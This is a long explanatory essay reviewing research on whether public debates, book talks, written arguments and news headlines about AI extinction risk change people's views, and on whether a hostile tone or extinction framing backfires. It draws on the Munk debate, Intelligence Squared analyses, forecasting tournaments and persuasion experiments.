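Suppose the two pairs in Toronto argued equally well, so that each persuaded the same fraction, s, of the people who had opened against them. The critics would lose 67s points and gain 33s:

critics' net loss = 67s − 33s = 34s

The critics would lose three points if only about 9% of each side switched, because 3 ÷ 34 ≈ 0.09. The four-point loss in some reports would require about 12% to switch, and the six-point loss on the recording would require 18%. The critics lose ground in each case because they started with more supporters. If the audience had started evenly split, the same switching rates would have left the vote unchanged.

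The economist Alex Tabarrok noticed a pattern like this in an early batch of Intelligence Squared debates, which had a similar format. He argued in Marginal Revolution's *Debating Economics* (2009) that if the teams are evenly matched on average, a position's support should rise about as often as it falls. Instead, positions that opened with less than half of the decided vote tended to gain. He considered whether this happened because people on both sides switched at the same rate, but doubted it, because that would push every question towards an even split, and outside the debates people often reach a consensus.

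That objection isn't decisive, because a debate gives both positions equal time and capable speakers, which the blue-cheese theory doesn't get elsewhere. Tabarrok thought it more likely that many people who called themselves undecided were lying. He couldn't believe that 30% of one audience had no opinion on whether it is wrong to pay for sex, and that most of them then formed one in a single evening. Someone who wants their side to win has a reason to hide their support at the start. But the published Munk result has no undecided category, so in Toronto that person would have had to vote for the other side first. Pinker's objection to betting on an audience vote therefore looks stronger, since money would give people another reason to misreport their views.

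The smaller side may also gain because its arguments are newer to most of the audience. One of von Wendt's readers thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points in Toronto, yet moved towards Bengio, mostly because they had told him nothing new. If others react the same way, some people who hold the majority view will move towards the smaller side because its arguments are new to them, even when those arguments are no better.

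*Winning a Debate* analyzes 88 debates in Intelligence Squared's American series, using records of how voters moved between for, against and undecided. The side arguing for the motion opened with at least 60% of the vote in seven of the debates and lost six of them. Bengio and Tegmark opened with 67%, so one might have predicted from the opening vote alone that they would lose. However, seven debates is a small sample, and the analysis found no such trend when the side with the large opening lead was arguing against the motion.

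In six of the 88 debates, the official loser had converted a larger share of both the undecided voters and the other side's supporters. One of these, in June 2018, was about whether safe spaces are dangerous. The side arguing that they are began with 57% of the audience, and the other side began with 25%. The "yes" side won over 44% of the other side's supporters and lost 26% of its own to the other side. But because it started with more supporters, it gained 11 points (44% of 25) and lost about 15 (26% of 57). These switches left it with a net loss of roughly four points, and Intelligence Squared declared the other side the winner.

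Yudkowsky lost an earlier AI debate in which both sides lost votes. In 2011, at a private event held by the trading firm Jane Street, he and Robin Hanson debated whether the first people to set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in AI, would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the pioneers of farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued that they would. He led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and trailed by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson won by the usual rule, with a net loss of seven votes to Yudkowsky's thirteen. Someone who checked the recording reported that more people had become undecided. Hanson put his own victory in quotation marks and remarked that contrarians usually win such debates.

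### How much a debate usually moves people

Three points is a small swing for these debates. *How to Win at Intelligence Squared US* (Drutman, 2016) examined 119 of them and found that the share of decided voters moved towards the winner by 10.3 percentage points on average. The median shift was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. Drutman suggested this was because audiences know less about scientific questions and have fewer party loyalties to guide them. The tendency for popular positions to lose support was also strongest on science and technology.

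Those figures aren't quite comparable with the Munk result, because Intelligence Squared lets people declare themselves undecided, and many who do so later pick a side. The Munk series is a closer comparison. Its 33 debates with a recorded result, from May 2008 to November 2026, had a median swing of six points, twice that of the AI debate. Pinker and Ridley won another Munk debate, against Gladwell and de Botton, with a two-point swing. The side opposing the motion has won 20 of the 33 debates and lost 11, with two draws, so LeCun and Mitchell's narrow win was not unusual. The published counts can also be wrong. After a 2018 debate on populism, the organisers had to withdraw the result they had announced, and the corrected vote showed no change.

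Debate results also depend on who attends. The blogger Mart tallied the results of the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York with a libertarian following. In debates where one side took a libertarian position, that side won 16, lost five and drew two. It seems more likely that the audience was receptive to libertarian arguments than that libertarians argue unusually well.

This doesn't make the arguments irrelevant. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, studied the transcripts of 108 Intelligence Squared debates. Eventual winners took up more of the points their opponents introduced during the open discussion than losers did, usually to dispute them. In a sample of 50 such exchanges checked by hand, the responding team challenged the point in 26 and supported it in seven, while many of the other 17 weren't really about the same point. A statistical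 model using measures like these picked the winner about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of words each team spoke didn't help predict the winner.

The critics' failure to answer Mitchell's point about distraction may therefore have hurt them, as some viewers thought. However, Zhang and colleagues treated the before-and-after vote as unaffected by the audience's prior leaning, and the later figures on popular motions suggest that the leaning has some effect. A team that starts behind may be more likely both to attack its opponents' points and to win, even if the attacks don't cause the win.

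*Winning on the Merits* (2017) gives some further support to the idea that better arguments win. Researchers analysed 118 debates from the same series and had people who didn't know the results rate the topics the speakers raised. The raters considered 44% of the winners' material strong, compared with 30% of the losers'. Unlike arguments on X, these debates have a moderator and seven-minute opening statements. The researchers cautioned that the debates are more structured than most public arguments and have better-educated speakers and audiences.

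To learn whom a debate persuaded, an organiser would need to match each person's answers from before and after the debate, report movement in both directions and include those who became unsure. Kestin and Soares did most of this at Harvard.

### The Harvard book talk

On 11 March 2026 Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and people who work on AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Soares had to answer counterarguments, though from an interviewer rather than a debate opponent.

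The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the debate. The main question was about the likelihood of extinction or permanent disempowerment, and people were told to assume that AI companies went largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range to calculate averages. Of the about 180 people who attended, 129 answered the first survey, 113 answered the second, and 89 could be matched across the two.

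The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of them, 54 people, chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The change was concentrated among people who said they had known less about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
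| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before, and must have been the twenty-ninth to move up.

Equal switching could explain the Munk result but not this one, because this audience's mean began almost exactly at the middle of the scale, and random drift towards the middle would have left it there. Familiarity had no significant correlation with people's first estimates, and the differences between the groups appeared only afterwards, so the gradient doesn't arise because newcomers started out less worried and had more room to increase their estimates.

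The matching also avoids the worst problem with the Munk vote, because it compares each person's second answer with their own first one. But 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the mean rise across the 129 people who took the first survey would have been about 4.4 points, instead of the 6.4 among those who answered both.

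The gradient also has a weakness, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard an hour of unexpected arguments may have decided that they knew only "a little" before, while someone who heard nothing new may have felt like an expert. If so, being persuaded would partly determine which row of the table a person fell into. Asking about familiarity before the event would have avoided this.

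The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke they already put the risk at about three times the mean estimate AI researchers gave in 2023. Before he spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% did afterwards. The share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%. Engineers who had come for a talk on chip design might have reacted quite differently.

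The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from people answering the same question twice, or from wanting to please a speaker who was still in the room. Anonymity reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. Soares co-wrote the paper about the effect of his own talk with the man who interviewed him. The two were open about most of the limits, and their involvement doesn't make the figures wrong. But both had an interest in the event going well, and nobody without such an interest has repeated the study.

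Even so, the Harvard survey is better evidence about persuasion than the Munk vote. It suggests that an hour on extinction, including objections, can make newcomers somewhat more worried, and it shows no sign that many of them recoil. We can't tell whether the effect lasted, because people gave their second answers the same evening. Research on elections gives some reason to doubt that it did. Le Pennec and Pons (2019) compared voters' intentions with their later votes across 62 elections since 1952 and found that televised debates did not affect people's choices. They concluded that the information voters receive continuously matters more. But voters usually know far more about the main parties than newcomers know about AI risk, so a single book talk may have more effect than a televised election debate.

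### Arguments without a speaker

An informal American survey of about 570 people tested written arguments instead of a debate. The two people who ran it had been writing up arguments for AI risk for a wiki, and wanted to know whether the ones they found weak would also fail to convince the public. Each participant estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again.

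In the first of four rounds, 21 people lowered their estimates of AI risk, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who became less worried still called the argument fairly compelling. This puzzled the organisers, who then considered that the counterarguments listed beneath each argument might explain it. They removed the counterarguments in two later rounds, and estimates rose overall. In the largest round, of 500 participants, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points.

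This is the closest thing to direct evidence that a warning about AI can leave people less worried. The likely cause is the objections printed beside the warning. But the evidence is weak, because only 40 people took part in the first round and the organisers compared one round with another instead of randomly assigning who saw the counterarguments. The result also doesn't mean that critics should hide objections. Kestin put objections to Soares and the audience's estimates still rose, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them.

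The survey's estimates are also noisy. Participants who used a slider changed their answers more often in both directions than those who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot on a slider twice. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate of the danger from 26% to zero. The organisers also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It ranked third from top for being "compelling" but third from bottom at raising people's estimates of the danger.

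The organisers' warning about that last word also applies to debates. Listeners can enjoy an argument and call it convincing without believing its conclusion any more than they did before. Applause and polls on who spoke best are therefore poor substitutes for asking people what they think of the risk.

### Months of argument between forecasters

Critics and sceptics sometimes say that their opponents would change their minds if they listened properly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tested this with people who had plenty of time and a reason to listen.

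In the summer of 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together specialists in various catastrophic risks and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They discussed threats to humanity's survival for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and exchanged millions of words. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group did much to change the other's views.

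The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller and more focused exchange. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the concerned group's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 as 20%, and the sceptics' as 0.12%. The two groups remained far apart, and the version in the journal Risk Analysis, Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, refers in its subtitle to "the limits of adversarial collaboration".

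Part of the gap could have come from the Institute's definition of an existential catastrophe, which was extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", with the world population staying below a million, or the world economy staying tiny, for at least a million years. Someone might expect a terrible disaster without expecting that. So the researchers also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The disagreement was narrower on this question but still large. The median sceptic's answer was higher than before, at 1%, while the median concerned participant's answer was 32%.

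These forecasters had weeks or months, while the Toronto audience had one evening. They also had to explain their numbers and had no crowd to entertain. Their exchanges should have produced much more agreement if the staged format were the main obstacle, as Pinker's complaints about debates might suggest. They didn't, which fits the Harvard result that people who already knew the arguments well hardly changed their minds. Someone who has thought about AI for years has probably heard the other side's best arguments and found reasons to reject them.

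Other fields have had somewhat more success with this kind of collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars about joint projects with their academic opponents. About 34% reported some change in belief and 24% reported none, while for 41% the answer was complicated. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but many came away with a clearer idea of when it holds. They usually had an advantage over the forecasters because they could run an experiment together, whereas no quick experiment can settle what AI will have done by 2100.

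Shorter-term predictions may help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a plan to use some of its questions, which resolve by 2030, to check whether people who are good at predicting five to eight years ahead hold different views about existential risk. The two exchanges took place in 2022 and 2023, before most of the recent advances in AI. They are good evidence that argument alone didn't bring the sides together, but participants who have since watched AI systems solve famous mathematical problems might give different estimates today.

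## Does a combative tone make people reject an argument?

The main gap in the evidence is that no published experiment seems to have varied the tone of a warning about AI, or tested how an audience reacts when someone calls the speaker a "doomer". In many experiments on other disputes, including war, gun control and vaccines, contradicting people seldom moved them further from the speaker's view, and insults usually reduced respect for the speaker more than they reduced the speaker's persuasiveness. The main exception is when an insult targets a position that the reader cares about deeply.

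### Does contradiction push people the other way?

The suspicion that a combative tone makes people reject an argument is old. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) traces it to a 1944 study in which three researchers noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made it famous much later.

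Nyhan and Reifler gave mock news articles to students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For a randomly chosen group, the article added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who saw this correction believed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32% of those who didn't see it. Among everyone else, 13% of those who saw the correction believed it had, compared with 22% of those who didn't. The following year, with 197 students, the same thing happened with a claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue. Among conservatives, 67% of those who saw a correction agreed with the claim, compared with 36% of those who didn't.

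One proposed explanation for why an argument might backfire is that people who meet an unwelcome fact look for replies to it. If they look hard enough, they can finish with more arguments for their old view than they started with. This is usually what people fear when they say a debate about AI will "entrench" the other side.

But the result was fragile. Only 33 conservatives took part in the Iraq experiment, so different answers from about five people could explain the whole gap. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the experiment in 2006 with simpler wording, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons. They also tried to correct a belief more common among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. That correction didn't change liberals' beliefs, but it didn't backfire either.

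Larger studies have mostly not found this effect. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) describe five experiments in which two other political scientists tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire. Guess and Coppock report that an earlier stage of that project found one backfire in 36 tests, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Nyhan now thinks people made too much of his finding. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021), he calls such effects "extremely rare in practice" and says that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He argues that false beliefs survive mainly because corrections wear off, fail to reach the people who need them, or are outweighed by politicians repeating the false claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate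 in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share had fallen back to its earlier level. This suggests that an AI critic's audience is more likely to forget a good argument than to harden its views in response.

Nyhan also reports that people often accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for instance by changing whom they blame. A reader could likewise accept every claim in an essay about how fast AI is improving and conclude that the future looks wonderful.

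Most of these experiments corrected factual claims that somebody could check, but well-informed people disagree about forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe, and no official report can settle the matter. Guess and Coppock ran experiments on disputed policies, which are a closer match. In June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed graphs about gun laws and gun deaths to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans. Some people saw evidence in favour of gun control, others saw evidence against it, and a control group saw neither. Neither supporters nor opponents of stricter laws moved away from the evidence they saw, even though the country was arguing heatedly about guns. Two further experiments on other disputed subjects found no backlash either.

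An average can hide a minority who moved the wrong way, as it did at the Harvard event on AI risk, so Guess and Coppock also looked at the spread of answers. If the evidence had persuaded some people and driven others away, their answers would probably have been more spread out than the control group's. In the gun study, the spread was about the same in all three groups. Guess and Coppock treat this as only partial evidence, because other patterns of change could also affect the spread.

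Another reason to be careful with stories of people driven away by an argument is that people may misjudge how their own views changed. In a well-known 1979 experiment, students read mixed evidence about the death penalty and reported that it had strengthened whatever view they already held. Velez and Liu note that later researchers failed to find this polarisation when they measured students' actual attitudes instead of asking them how their views had changed. Someone who writes that the latest doom essay has made them more optimistic about AI may be making the same mistake.

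### Attacks on the views people care about most

People who believed in backfire reasonably objected that most people don't care enough about the topics in these experiments to defend their views. Velez and Liu designed five experiments to address that objection. They asked each participant to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model, then wrote arguments about that position. In the first experiment, participants began with an average certainty of 97 out of 100.

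In two experiments, with 1,782 and 1,137 usable responses, people read short, fairly neutral arguments against their positions, and their views either stayed the same or became slightly less certain. For the next experiment, Velez and Liu recruited 2,000 people and had a language model write a passionate but civil paragraph against each person's position. People who read the rebuttal agreed with their own position less strongly than those who read an unrelated text, by half a point on a seven-point scale.

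Velez and Liu then told the model to attack what the person had said in emotionally charged language. A participant who wanted public universities to be free, for example, read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was "time to stop expecting handouts". Because so many people had already given the highest possible score for certainty, they used two new scales that left more room for scores to change. One measured how willing people were to defend their position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech, and the other measured what they would give up for it.

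Among 2,017 people, the attack raised willingness to defend the position by 0.19 points and willingness to bear costs by 0.18 points. Both effects were modest, but the rise in willingness to bear costs was more than half the gap between the least and most politically knowledgeable people in the control group.

The last experiment, with 1,922 people, compared both tones with an unrelated text. The civil argument reduced people's willingness to defend their position by 0.22 points. The hostile argument had almost no effect on that willingness, although it had increased it in the previous experiment. On this scale, then, there was a tone penalty but no backfire. The hostile argument did backfire on the other scale, raising willingness to bear costs by 0.20 points, while the civil argument's effect there was small enough to be due to chance.

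Most people probably wouldn't name AI as their most important political issue, so an abusive essay about it is unlikely to harden them in this way. Someone who has spent a career building AI, or trying to stop it, might well react like Velez and Liu's participants. Those people also have unusual power to respond, because they run companies, fund campaigns and advise governments. The experiments measured readiness to speak out and make sacrifices, which is closer to counter-mobilisation than to a change in belief. However, they recorded only what people said they would do, and the attacks were machine-written, with no known person behind them. A public insult from a famous opponent could hurt more, or be easier to dismiss.

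### Rude arguments in front of bystanders

Most people who come across a quarrel about AI are bystanders. The best-known experiment on such bystanders concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at an extremely small scale. In *The "Nasty Effect"*, Anderson, Brossard and colleagues (2014) chose nanotechnology because it was new and most Americans didn't understand it well.

Researchers showed a representative sample of Americans the same neutral blog post about a technology's risks and benefits, followed by reader comments. The comments always made the same points, but some people saw polite versions and others saw rude ones. Live Science's *Trolls' Online Comments Skew Perception of Science* gives an example of a rude comment calling anyone who can't see the benefits an idiot. That article reports a sample of 1,183 people, while a news report reproduced in Scientific American's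 *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* gives 2,338.

Among people in that report who were already wary of nanotechnology, 46% of those who saw polite comments thought the risks were high and 43% thought they were low. For those who saw rude comments, the figures were 52% and 32%. Highly religious readers were also more likely than less religious ones to see nanotechnology as risky after reading rude comments, according to UW-Madison, where several of the researchers worked.

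This experiment didn't measure whether rudeness turns an audience against the speaker, though people often cite it as evidence that it does. The comments came from a crowd, not from one person trying to persuade, and the harm that Anderson and colleagues identified was polarisation, with readers' existing values counting for more. An AI critic might even welcome the result among wary readers, since rudeness left them more worried about the technology, but would have a problem with everyone else, because the effect differed according to whether people already supported the technology.

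The finding may also depend on the subject. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?* ("Does the 'nasty effect' exist?", 2020), a University of Zurich research report, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment with 162 people, randomly assigned to read about nanotechnology or nuclear power. The effect appeared only for nuclear power, where it depended on what people already thought. With roughly 80 people per technology, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect for nanotechnology. But people tend to have firmer opinions about nuclear power, so the result fits the pattern in Velez and Liu's work, where rudeness mattered to people who already had a view to defend.

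Like AI, nanotechnology is new and technical, with promised benefits and uncertain dangers. However, far more people have now used a chatbot than had ever thought about nanoparticles. Opinions on AI may therefore be growing less like opinions on nanotechnology and more like opinions on nuclear power. If so, rude exchanges about AI would divide people more than they did a few years ago.

The setting also matters. The Scientific American piece notes that the writer of the blog post took no part in the comments, and suggests that readers might react differently when the writer replies to them. It adds that some bloggers write for readers who find an unruly, contentious comment section welcoming. A combative post about AI may therefore reach readers who chose it partly because it is combative, and an experiment that assigns readers at random can't capture that choice.

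### What hostility does to a speaker's reputation

Rude people usually come across worse. In Graf, Erba and Harn's *The Role of Civility and Anonymity on Perceptions of Online Comments*, 170 participants thought less of uncivil commenters and trusted their information less, whether or not the commenters were anonymous. Science News' *When trolls come out from under their bridges* describes another experiment, in which people read a post about climate policy by an invented blogger. Both versions of the post gave the same reasoning, but one also insulted people who disagreed. Those who read the insulting version were less open-minded about the policy afterward.

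*Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports the largest experiments of this kind, four with a total of 3,226 Americans. Participants read an invented social media conversation between someone spreading misinformation and someone defending the science. In the hostile versions, the speakers used swear words, direct insults and capital letters. Readers consistently rated hostile messages as less competent than neutral ones, whichever side they came from.

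This seems to conflict with an older finding. In "Brilliant but Cruel", a 1983 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, people read extracts from real book reviews and judged the negative reviewers to be more intelligent and expert than the positive ones, but less likeable. The two results can both be true, because Amabile compared criticism with praise, while Schmid and Werner compared two versions of the same criticism, one with abuse added. A speaker may therefore seem more intelligent for criticizing an optimistic book, but lose that advantage by insulting its author.

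Warning of a danger may also make a person seem more knowledgeable. Pascal Boyer and Nora Parren reported in 2015 that people asked which of two sources knew more about something tended to choose the one that mentioned a possible danger. This didn't seem to be a general preference for negative information. If the finding applies to AI, critics have an advantage that Hollis Robbins overlooked when she guessed that the public sees only a frightened man and a calm one. But Boyer and Parren's participants were judging short pieces of information rather than rival experts, and in a debate about AI the person who denies the danger may also be a Turing Award winner.

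Many people trust scientists and defer to them, according to NC State's *Nuance or Conflict?*, an article about news coverage of emerging technologies. But eminent scientists are on both sides of the AI debate, so listeners can't settle it that way and may look for other signs of who knows best. If a speaker's manner is one of those signs, hostility could weaken an argument about AI more than one about vaccines, where most experts agree, though no experiment has tested this.

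### Is it better to answer an opponent or stay away?

People can lose respect for a speaker and still accept the argument. In six experiments on science denial, published in 2019 with 1,773 participants in total, Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch compared replying to a denier with staying silent. When the denier went unanswered, the audience became less favourable to behaviour such as vaccination. Giving the facts or exposing the denier's rhetorical tricks reduced the damage, but doing both showed no extra benefit. They found no sign that replying backfired, even among groups more likely to resist it, such as American conservatives.

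Schmid and Werner used a similar scenario but also tested the effect of tone. In three of their experiments, the argument was about a vaccine against dysomeria, a fictitious disease that Schmid and Betsch had also used. They measured people's attitude to the vaccine and their intention to have it before and after the conversation. The differences below are in points on a 0–100 scale, adjusted for people's earlier answers.

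| Comparison | Experiment | Intention to get vaccinated | Attitude to vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile reply against neutral reply | 1 (521 people) | −3.1 | −2.8 |
| Hostile reply against neutral reply | 3 (1,200 people) | −0.9 | −1.5 |
| Hostile reply against no reply | 2 (310 people) | +2.7 | +4.5 |
| Hostile reply against no reply | 3 (1,200 people) | +5.2 | +5.5 |
| Neutral reply against no reply | 3 (1,200 people) | +6.1 | +7.0 |

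The effect of a hostile reply on intentions in the second experiment was small enough to be due to chance, as were the differences between hostile and neutral replies in the third. A hostile tone therefore made a reply less effective by about three points at most, and a hostile reply was still better than none. A fourth experiment, with 1,195 people, tested replies about genetically modified food, and again people who saw a reply ended up more favourable than those who saw none.

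Readers thought hostile speakers were less competent but were almost as persuaded by them. In Schmid and Werner's analysis, people who considered a reply competent tended to be more persuaded by it, but the connection was weak, so even a large loss of apparent competence reduced persuasion by only a few points. Readers may have taken in the counterarguments while disliking the person who made them.

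This finding is hard to apply to AI because the science on vaccines is settled. Neither side in the AI dispute can claim to be simply correcting a denier, although both sometimes talk as if they were. Schmid and Werner also varied the denier's tone, which gets around this problem. Hostility slightly weakened the misinformation too. In the third experiment, people who read the hostile version were 2.4 points more willing to be vaccinated than those who read the neutral one, and 3.7 points more favourable to vaccination. The effect was small for both sides, so how much a hostile tone weakens an argument doesn't seem to depend much on who is right. That makes a similar effect in arguments about AI more plausible.

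The advice about exposing rhetorical tricks is harder to apply to the AI debate. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* describes World Health Organization guidance on how to expose them. If someone says that vaccines should be 100% safe, for instance, the speaker can point out that no medical product is. An optimist could try the same reply on a critic who wants proof that a powerful AI is safe before anyone builds it. But the critic thinks a single failure could be final, and if that is right, demanding a very high standard isn't a trick. Whether the demand is reasonable depends on how large the danger is, which is what the two sides dispute.

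These experiments also provide little evidence about changing an opponent's mind. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (2020), which used the same invented disease in a mock television debate, deliberately did not recruit from among science deniers, who were expected to be much less willing than the general public to change their minds. The benefit of replying is its effect on onlookers, so an AI critic who argues with a hostile investor should judge the result by how onlookers respond.

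In the experiments, the denier had already spoken, and the only choice was whether to reply. Someone who sees a popular post saying that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone next year, is in a similar position, but someone invited to a debate that won't take place without them is not. When Pinker turned down Alexander's challenge, there was no event at which Alexander could speak unopposed. The World Health Organization guidance allows for this difference, since it recommends rebuttal but also advises people to avoid giving a denier centre stage.

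There is less evidence on how to word a reply than on whether to make one. *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer* (2025) cites a rule of thumb from crisis communication research that any response to criticism is better than none, but says there is only limited evidence on what a comment should look like to counter false claims about science on social media.

### What a test with AI would need

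The insults in these experiments were cruder than most of what AI critics and optimists say to each other. Schmid and Werner's hostile speakers swore and typed in capitals, and readers easily told them from the polite ones. Much of the hostility about AI is closer to condescension. In one online discussion among people worried about AI, a participant praised Yudkowsky's list of ten "obvious" reasons why AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but then noticed the word "obvious", which seemed to imply that anyone who disagreed was a moron. Another participant couldn't see what was wrong with it. Since readers who share Yudkowsky's worries disagreed about whether the word was insulting, it is hard to know how the general public would take it.

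A useful experiment would give participants the same optimistic argument about AI and then randomly assign them a civil reply, a condescending reply, an abusive reply or no reply. Another group would read nothing about AI, to test whether the exchange as a whole had helped the critic's case. The experimenters would have to measure trust in the speaker separately from belief in the risk, and measure both again some weeks later, because a bad impression of the speaker might last longer than the argument's effect or fade sooner. Repeating the experiment with a critic speaking first and an optimist replying would show whether rudeness hurts both sides equally.

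Such an experiment would have to be large. The gap in attitudes between hostile and neutral replies in Schmid and Werner's third experiment was 0.09 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size in a simple comparison of two groups, the usual formula gives:

people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ 0.09² ≈ 1,940

Asking people for their views beforehand would reduce the number of participants needed. But a sample of the general public would still include few people who work on AI or campaign about it, so the experimenters would have to recruit them separately to find out whether insults harden their views.

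## Do extinction warnings persuade people or put them off?

In experiments, people who read warnings that AI could cause human extinction have usually become a little more worried about extinction, and they have kept worrying about the harm AI does now. But when people had to choose the most persuasive of several messages about AI, they tended to put extinction last. These results are compatible, because a warning can persuade people and still be less persuasive than the other messages.

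### What people believe after a warning

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they tested 10,800 people in three rounds, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in the main groups read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across groups. A control group saw no headlines, so the experiments could show whether the headlines backfired.

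People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June, so the headlines did not backfire. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about three or four false positives even if none of the hypotheses were true, so they corrected for the number of tests. Both differences remained statistically significant after the correction, but a 0.31-point difference on a ten-point version of the question did not.

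The quarter-point effect is small, but people read only five headlines. They answered just after reading, and their opinions may have drifted back within days.

An earlier study found that opinion moved in the same direction. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to inform the public about such dangers, gave 500 Americans and Dutch people a news article or video about AI and extinction, such as a CNN item on Stephen Hawking's warning. According to its *Paper Summary*, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates more than articles did. The study had no control group, and participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. In its count of individuals, the Observatory also grouped people whose estimates dropped with those whose estimates didn't change, so the count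 would hide a minority who reacted against the warning.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a much smaller pilot. Wilson gave 100 Americans one of four three-minute explainers each, then asked how it had affected them. Overall, 79% said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Among those who read an explainer that introduced superintelligence through an analogy, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned.

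These figures are weak evidence of persuasion. Wilson asked people to report their own change of mind instead of measuring their views before and after, and people often misjudge such changes. No participants read an unrelated text for comparison. Twenty of them were friends and family who, by Wilson's account, had put up with months of talk about AI risk. Wilson also wrongly cites an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as proof that the texts had a moderate impact. Cohen's f measures how much the four texts' effects differed from one another, so it would have been zero if all four had affected readers equally, however strongly. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the pilot doesn't show which text campaigners should use.

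The informal survey of about 570 Americans, in which a list of counterarguments seemed to reverse the effect of a warning, also gives weak evidence about which arguments work best. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that estimates of the danger rose most after arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand. Arguments about dangerous new agents did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. That appeal gave 5% as an example of the chance experts assign to extinction, while participants' average estimate had started at 24%. One reader suggested that the expert figure had pulled their estimates down. If so, the same figure could alarm someone who had never considered the danger and reassure someone who had already guessed a higher number. But the main round split 500 people among eleven arguments, about 45 for each, so the ranking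 could easily change if the survey were repeated.

### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

In 2023 *Nature*'s editors wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) makes a similar complaint to the editorial's, arguing that stories of catastrophe obscure the conflicts that the industry's growth is causing now over electricity, water, working conditions and the use of people's data.

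Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this "distraction hypothesis". If it were true of individual readers, people who had just read about extinction would have cared less about immediate harms than the control group did. The table gives the differences between the two groups. Researchers usually treat a difference as more than chance if its adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Round | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
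|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
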